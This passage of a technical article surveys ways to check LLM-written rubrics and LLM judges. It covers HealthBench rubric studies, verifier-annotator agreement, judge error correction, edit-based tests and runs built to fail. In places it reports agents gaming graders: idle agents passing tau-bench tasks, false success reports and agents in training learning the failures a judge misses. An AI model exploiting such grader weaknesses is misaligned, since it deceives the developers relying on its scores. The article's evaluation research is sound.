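They had a small model, Qwen3-14B, write rubrics for medical questions from HealthBench. In one version, it saw only the question. In the other, which gives RubricRAG its name, it also saw the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions. With a similarity threshold of 0.2, the rates were:

| Measure | Question alone | With similar rubrics |
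|---|---|---|
| Missed | 56.4% | 41.2% |
| Invented | 55.7% | 41.6% |
| Redundant pairs | 12.6% | 17.0% |

Seeing similar rubrics helped the model cover more of what the physicians wanted but also led to more repetition. The rates are useful for comparing the two methods but mean little on their own, because they depend on the threshold. If the threshold is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the share of invented criteria in the first version drops from 55.7% to 8.7%. Some criteria counted as "invented" may also be sensible ones that didn't occur to the physician.

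One of the paper's examples shows why similarity to an expert's rubric isn't enough. A woman in labor at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help with prolonged labor, and deducts 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Perhaps the physicians had two kinds of pressure in mind, but a judge could easily reward and penalize the same sentence. A model that copied both criteria would get a perfect similarity score.

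The rubric that Qwen3-14B wrote from the question alone has a worse problem, because five of its ten criteria subtract points for good behavior. For example, an answer loses 4 points if it "does not downplay the urgency" of complications. These five criteria subtract 17 points in total and the other five add 17, so an answer that did everything right would score 0.

Reversed signs may have been common. When Dhole and Agichtein graded physicians' own answers with rubrics that a model had written from the question alone, the average score was slightly below zero, compared with 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics. When the model first saw example rubrics, even for unrelated questions, the average rose to 0.40, perhaps because the examples showed it how to write a penalty. Anyone who works out the score of an ideal answer by hand will quickly find a reversed sign, which a similarity measure that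 compares only wording can't detect.

Grading an attempt to reproduce a scientific paper is a harder test. Expert rubrics for this take a lot of work to write. Starace and colleagues developed the rubrics for *PaperBench* with each paper's authors, and the benchmark has 8,316 separately gradable tasks. *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of generating such rubrics with two models. The more elaborate methods produced rubrics whose scores agreed much better with those from the reference rubrics, and the best method came close to the human baseline. Similarity in wording improved less, so a developer who looked only at wording would have underestimated the gain.

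The same study found that the models' rubrics were often too fine-grained, adapted poorly to the paper's field and leaned toward high scores. Someone reading the rubric could notice the first two faults, but the third is much harder to spot because every criterion can look reasonable while the whole set is too easy to pass.

### What the text cannot show

Reading a rubric also can't establish whether meeting its criteria makes an answer better. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested this by editing answers. Three models wrote rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions. Judged by their wording, all three sets were moderately similar to the physicians' rubrics, at around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sets differed from one another by at most 0.04. (A stricter definition of similarity, which required one criterion to imply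 the other, gave values as low as 0.1.)

GPT-5.6-Terra then revised its own answers to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric, and a judge regraded them with the physicians' rubric. With rubrics from Claude Opus 5, the net gain was 11% of the physicians' criteria that the original answers had failed. With rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. The similarity scores had not shown that an agent could meet every criterion in either of these two rubrics without doing better on the physicians' rubric.

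The model-written rubrics looked more useful in the opposite test, where GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to fail every criterion in them. The edited answers lost 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had met. However, the edits also cut the answers to 42% of their original length on average, which weakens this evidence because cutting that much would hurt an answer under almost any rubric.

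Faults in a rubric's text also only weakly predict how well judges will do. Qi and colleagues found that judges were more likely to disagree with people's preferences when a rubric had more failure modes, but the correlation was only 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Wording may still influence verdicts in ways a reader wouldn't notice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a simple model that reads only the rubric, not the answer, and predicts an LLM judge's verdicts better than chance. The wording may sway the judge, or it may only indicate which criteria are hard to meet. To find out, a developer would have to reword a criterion without changing its meaning and grade the same answers again.

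People think of some requirements only after seeing the work. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open scientific problems, therefore measures a rubric's coverage using weaknesses listed by scientists who have read AI-written follow-ups to their own papers. Coverage is the share of those criticisms that at least one existing criterion addresses. The shop could ask staff to read 20 of its refund agent's runs and write down everything that bothers them, then check whether the rubric covers each complaint. If several people object that the agent emailed the customer before the payment had gone through, and no criterion mentions the order of those steps, the rubric probably needs one.

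## Checking the scores a rubric gives

A developer needs graded runs to find out whether a judge using the refund rubric will pass emails that never mention a refund, because reading the rubric can't show this. The developer can compare the judge's verdicts with people's, edit a run to see whether the right verdict changes, grade the same run twice, or grade runs that deserve to fail.

### Agreement with people

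Researchers have mostly tested LLM judges by comparing their scores with human scores. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) call this a test of convergent validity, which is how well a measure correlates with a trusted measure of the same thing. They argue that this test offers weak support when the human scores are doubtful. For example, three papers compared LLM judges with the same human ratings of fluency, but one gave its judge no definition of fluency and another made up its own.

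CUAVerifierBench, the set of labeled web runs from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, shows how much the result of checking a rubric's scores can depend on how researchers collect human labels. In-house experts labeled 140 of the runs. Pairs of outside annotators graded the other 106 twice, first without seeing the Universal Verifier's result and then after seeing it.

The table compares three judges with the human labels on outcome. Here a false positive is a failed run that the judge passes.

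| Judge and model | Kappa (140 runs) | Kappa (106 runs) | False positives (140 / 106) | False negatives (140 / 106) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

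The Universal Verifier had the highest kappa on both sets. A developer who used it to choose training examples would admit few bad runs but lose almost a third of the good ones. Its estimate of an agent's success rate would probably be too low.

Both kappas for the Universal Verifier are probably too high. The 0.64 comes from the 140 runs that its designers used to develop it. The results for the RubricCraft rubrics that graded the workbooks used to repair them have the same weakness. The 106 runs are a fairer test in that respect, but the 0.58 measures agreement with labels that annotators gave after seeing the verifier's result. Kappa against the blind labels was only 0.39.

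Two annotators grading blind had a kappa of 0.57, well above the verifier's 0.39. This undermines the claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, which holds only if the comparison uses labels the verifier could have influenced.

### Better evidence or deference

The annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts after seeing the verifier's reasons, mostly from success to failure. All but one of the changes moved toward the verifier's verdict. Their agreement with the verifier, measured by kappa, rose from 0.39 to 0.63, although the verifier had not changed. (The 0.58 in the table is an average over three runs of the verifier.) By a rough calculation from the error rates, the annotators called about 28% of the runs successes at first and about 16% afterward.

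Some of these changes surely came from better evidence. In one task, the agent had to find a weekly house cleaner, and an annotator gave it credit for selecting a "weekly" filter. According to the verifier's explanation, the recommended cleaner came from a different source, where nothing confirmed weekly visits. Anyone can check that against the screenshots. The annotators also didn't accept all of the verifier's judgments. Their combined verdict differed from the verifier's on about 22 of the 106 runs before they saw its reasons, and still differed on about 10 afterward.

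But the annotators would also have moved toward the verifier's verdicts if they were deferring to it. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring, in which people's estimates drift toward a number they have already seen, even an uninformative one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) looks for this effect in LLM judges. The annotators may have been susceptible to something similar, because they read a detailed explanation and then only had to say whether they agreed with it.

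The study had no control group, so it can't separate the two explanations. A developer could test them by sometimes showing annotators a wrong verdict with plausible reasons. If annotators accepted wrong verdicts nearly as often as right ones, most of the changes would be deference. The developer could also show them the relevant screenshot without a verdict. For now, it seems reasonable to treat 0.39 as a low estimate, since blind annotators miss faults, and 0.63 as a high one. The informed labels also put the other two judges at a disadvantage, because the annotators never saw those judges' reasons.

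Blind labels can be wrong too. An expert on the same project rechecked 30 runs that another benchmark's annotators had called successes and rejected eight. In one of the eight, the agent was supposed to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

A small set of human labels can also improve the estimates from a much larger set that only the judge has graded. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the labels to estimate two rates: the share of real failures that the judge flags, d, and the share of good runs that it flags by mistake, a. If the true failure rate is t, the judge will flag a share f of all runs, where

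f = a + (d − a)t, so t = (f − a) / (d − a)

Suppose people label 100 refund runs, and the judge flags 90% of the failures and 5% of the good runs. If it then flags 13.5% of 5,000 new runs, the failure rate corrected for the judge's errors is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%.

That figure is less certain than you would expect from 5,000 runs. If the 5% comes from 90 good runs, its standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, and an error of that size would make the corrected rate as low as 7.5% or as high as 12.4%. Feng and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by setting a stricter threshold when they test whether a model's failure rate is low enough. They prove that the judge must be accurate enough for their method to be more powerful than using the human labels alone.

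The correction also relies on the judge making the same kinds of mistakes on the new runs. That is a fair assumption for more runs by the same agent, but not for an agent in training, which may be learning to produce the failures that the judge misses.

### Labels that surface form can predict

A judge can agree with people because both favor a certain length or format. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agreement this could produce. It tested simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, to predict which of two answers was marked as better in public sets of labels. Random guessing would be right half the time. The predictors matched 55% of the labels in RM-Bench, 62% in RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

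RewardBench tried to prevent this by ensuring preferred answers were no longer than rejected ones, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench did better, probably because it includes every pair in three styles.

Agreement alone is weak evidence. A judge that matched 70% of the MT-Bench votes would be 20 points better than guessing, but less than three points better than a program that ignores what the answers mean. Agreement of 85% would be much more impressive, but the developer still couldn't tell whether the judge had noticed the quality the rubric was supposed to measure.

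The surface predictors had some advantage because they learned from each set's own labels, which an LLM judge usually doesn't do. People may also genuinely prefer shorter or better formatted answers, in which case some of the surface signal isn't a flaw in the labels. A surface predictor should still be the baseline. Before relying on a judge's agreement with people on refund emails, the shop should check how well word count alone predicts the human verdicts.

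### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

Chen and colleagues propose a more direct test. A valid judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality intact, and change when a small edit removes that quality. These requirements are independent. A judge that always outputs "yes" meets the first but never the second, so it could look excellent if tested only for consistency.

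Researchers tested seven LLM judges on whether they could tell when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The researchers made harmless edits to sentences, which changed the register, word order or formatting, and harmful ones, which made the claim broader ("in this basin" becomes "in all basins") or more certain ("may improve" becomes "improves"). Three people labeled 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence was the original, and the test used only edits that at least two of the three said had the intended effect. The judges graded the sentences on a scale, and the researchers set a cut-off for each judge so that its verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of the harmless edits.

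On average, the judges' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the harmful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive judge, detected 56.1% of the harmful edits, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9.3%. The judges detected edits that broadened a claim more often than edits that made one more certain (38.3% against 26.2%), and they detected the removal of a hedge such as "may" only 21.0% of the time.

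These figures don't show that LLM judges in general are this insensitive. All seven judges were fairly small or cheap models, and overclaiming is a subtle fault. A cut-off meant to discount the effect of harmless edits can also hide a small change in the judge's grade. But the test shows a weakness that a high agreement figure could easily conceal.

People also have to decide which edits are harmless. Chen and colleagues meant to count padding as harmless, but some of it used phrases like "as is well known", which add a claim. After the researchers filtered out such phrases, the annotators still couldn't agree on whether added detail changed a claim, so the researchers dropped those edits from the test.

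The refund rubric suits this test well because its criteria are narrow. The table lists edits to a perfect run and the verdicts each edit should change.

| Edit | Verdicts that should change |
|---|---|
| Reorder the sentences in the email | None |
| Write "$48.20" as "48.20 US dollars" in the email | None |
| Change the amount to $42.80 everywhere the agent or the payments system states it | The amount |
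| Change the amount to $42.80 in the email only | The email |
| Change the card number in the ledger and the trace | The card |
| Change "we have refunded" to "we have requested a refund of" in the email | The email |

This test extends the check that Mehta and colleagues recommend for a single criterion. The developer also checks that the other verdicts stayed the same. If changing the card number makes the judge fail the email too, the judge is showing a halo effect. The edits have to be consistent across the record. If the developer changed the amount in the ledger but left the old amount in the email, two verdicts should change, and the test would no longer isolate either one.

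Grading edited runs can't establish whether the rubric has the right criteria. A judge may also catch planted faults more easily than natural ones, so a good result on edited runs doesn't replace grading real failures.

### Regrading, rewording and changing the judge

Regrading the same runs with the same prompt shows how much scores vary by chance. Across such repeated trials, the Universal Verifier's agreement with people, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 because the model wrote a somewhat different rubric each time. A developer who changed the prompt and saw kappa rise by 0.05 could easily mistake random variation for an improvement. While an AI agent was tuning the verifier's prompts, a trial with no changes showed that an earlier gain had been due to chance.

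Stable verdicts can still depend on the wording of the instructions. To test this, the developer has to write several versions of the instructions with the same meaning and grade the same runs with each. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, warns that three versions are too few for a precise estimate. If the verdicts on one criterion keep changing between versions, its wording is the first thing to fix.

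Changing the judge often makes a bigger difference. In the verifier paper, seven models graded the 140 runs with the same rubrics. GPT-4o passed 34% of the runs that people had called failures and rejected 14% of the successes. GPT-5.2 passed none of the failures and rejected 28% of the successes. With these error rates, the agent's success rate would be roughly 64% as graded by GPT-4o and 42% as graded by GPT-5.2, compared with 58% as graded by people. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even with an identical rubric.

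None of these tests can show that a stable score is correct, since different judges can share the same mistaken assumption.

### Reliability coefficients describe the sample too

Some statistics from educational testing seem to offer a shortcut, because they need only one round of grading and no human labels. KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items, is an example:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of the total scores)

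Here K is the number of criteria and p is the share of runs that meet each one. The formula has no term for the judge. Suppose a judge that makes no mistakes grades 100 refund runs. If each of the four criteria fails in five runs and no run fails more than one criterion, KR-20 is −0.25. If the same judge grades 50 runs that meet all four criteria and 50 that meet none, KR-20 is 1.

Zhu found the same problem with real verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-item checklists, and KR-20 was 0.5223 on the 180 answers for which Zhu's software could read all its verdicts. The correct verdicts for the same answers gave 0.5231, so a judge that made no errors would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

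Correlations with human scores have a similar weakness. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) found strong overall correlations between human and LLM scores, but people gave high scores to every matching pair of records. The paper notes that such a narrow range by itself lowers the correlation. Developers should therefore report how much the runs vary alongside any such correlation.

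Error rates for each criterion are more useful, though they require correct labels. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the points an answer had left out and rejected only 0.1% of those it had included. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which to rewrite. Unreadable verdicts also need reporting. Zhu excluded 30 of the 210 answers because of them, and counting those verdicts as errors would raise the error rate to 18.3%.

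### Whether a more elaborate method helps

If a judge disagrees with people, it is tempting to build a more complicated one. The research organization RAND tested whether this works. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of grading open-ended work:

- **Single rubric:** the model reads the whole rubric and gives a score in one call.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
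- **List of items:** the model gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on each listed item, and the verdicts are added up.
- **Decomposition:** a model splits a broad rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- **Prompt optimization:** a program searches for better instructions, using artificial examples.

The study tested how well five models graded student essays, responses to harmful requests, biology answers and agents' attempts to order DNA. The table shows the average gap between GPT-4.1's grade and the expert's, as a share of the grading scale, so lower is better.

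| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Prompt optimization | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric did best overall, but three small models graded the biology answers more accurately one item at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error, for example, fell from 0.263 to 0.155. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many criteria at once.

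RAND's headline result is that the single rubric cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points. The baselines also used a single rubric, but with weaker models, so the improvement shows the benefit of a better model, not of a simpler method.

The study also isn't evidence against atomic criteria, because its decomposition method had a model break up a broad scale and tune the weights on artificial examples, rather than having an expert write narrow criteria for each task. The experts had graded each essay as a whole, which probably favored a judge that did the same. The models were also fairly old by 2026. Still, the results are a good reason to try the whole rubric in one call first, and to keep a more elaborate method only if its scores match people's scores more closely on new runs.

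### Runs that should fail

Some of the most revealing tests of a rubric need no human grading, because the developer already knows what the score should be. For example, an agent that does nothing should score near zero, whether or not it reports success.

Benchmarks have failed this test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In some of the tasks, the user requests something the airline doesn't allow, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is then an unchanged database, which an agent can produce by doing nothing, even if it doesn't know the rules.

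The refund rubric has a milder version of this fault, since an idle agent scores 0.25 for leaving other orders alone. An agent that sends the right amount to a stranger's card, alters another order and misstates the refund in its email also scores 0.25. The table shows two ways to remove the idle agent's credit. The penalty version adds up the scores on the other three criteria, subtracts 1 if another order changed, and divides the total by three.

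| Run | Original rubric | Other orders as a penalty | Other orders as a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing but reports success | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct refund, but another order changed | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Correct refund | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second row assumes that the judge checks the ledger and the mailbox. A judge that relied on the closing message could give that run 1.00, so both failures are worth running. For requests that the shop should decline, the rubric can also require the agent to tell the customer why, so that an agent can't pass by not replying.

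In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested their own benchmark, in which agents download and clean trade records, by submitting deliberate failures. Its 100-point rubric covered correctness, completeness and four other qualities. A submission with no records but tidy supporting information scored 0.648. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones. The "correctness" criterion only compared the number of records with the number the agent reported. When the researchers attached a contradictory report to the correct records, the score dropped by 0.398.

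Another useful test is to score a simple program that uses no language model. On this benchmark, such a program scored 96.8 out of 100, while two leading models scored 97.5. The gap was small partly because the surrounding software handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the results, which left the models little to do. Zhang and colleagues found that comparing the submitted records with the true ones did not separate the models until the models also had to do these jobs themselves.

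Sometimes the grader doesn't run at all. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that one customer-service benchmark graded only 51% of a general-purpose agent's runs, compared with 98% for an agent built around tool calls. Grading every run raised the general-purpose agent's accuracy on 41 tasks from 0.30 to 0.43. Most of the gain came from tasks that pass whenever the database is unchanged, so some of it may be credit for doing nothing. But the agent's accuracy also rose from 0.28 to 0.33 on tasks that required a change. Grading every run reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings.

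An agent may also report success falsely because a tool gave it a false confirmation. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that a tool in MedAgentBench, a test built around medical records, replied that a request had "executed successfully" without saving anything. The graders looked for an acceptance message in the trace instead of checking the records. Before blaming an agent for a false report, a developer should make each change by hand and read the record back.

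### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, because they often lead to rubric changes that would make existing human labels outdated.

1. Grade an idle run, a run that only claims success and a perfect run. Fix the rubric or the judge until the first two score near 0 and the third scores 1.
2. Edit a few good runs and check that only the right verdicts change.
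3. Regrade a varied sample of real runs, first with the same prompt, then with reworded instructions and another judge. Rewrite the criteria whose verdicts keep changing.
4. Have at least two people grade a new sample blind. Report kappa, the judge's error rates for each criterion and the accuracy of a predictor that uses only length.
5. Show the graders the judge's reasons where they disagree with it, along with some deliberately wrong verdicts. Keep both sets of labels.
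6. Repeat the first two steps whenever the rubric, the judge or the agent's tools change, and collect new human labels when the agent starts to fail in new ways.
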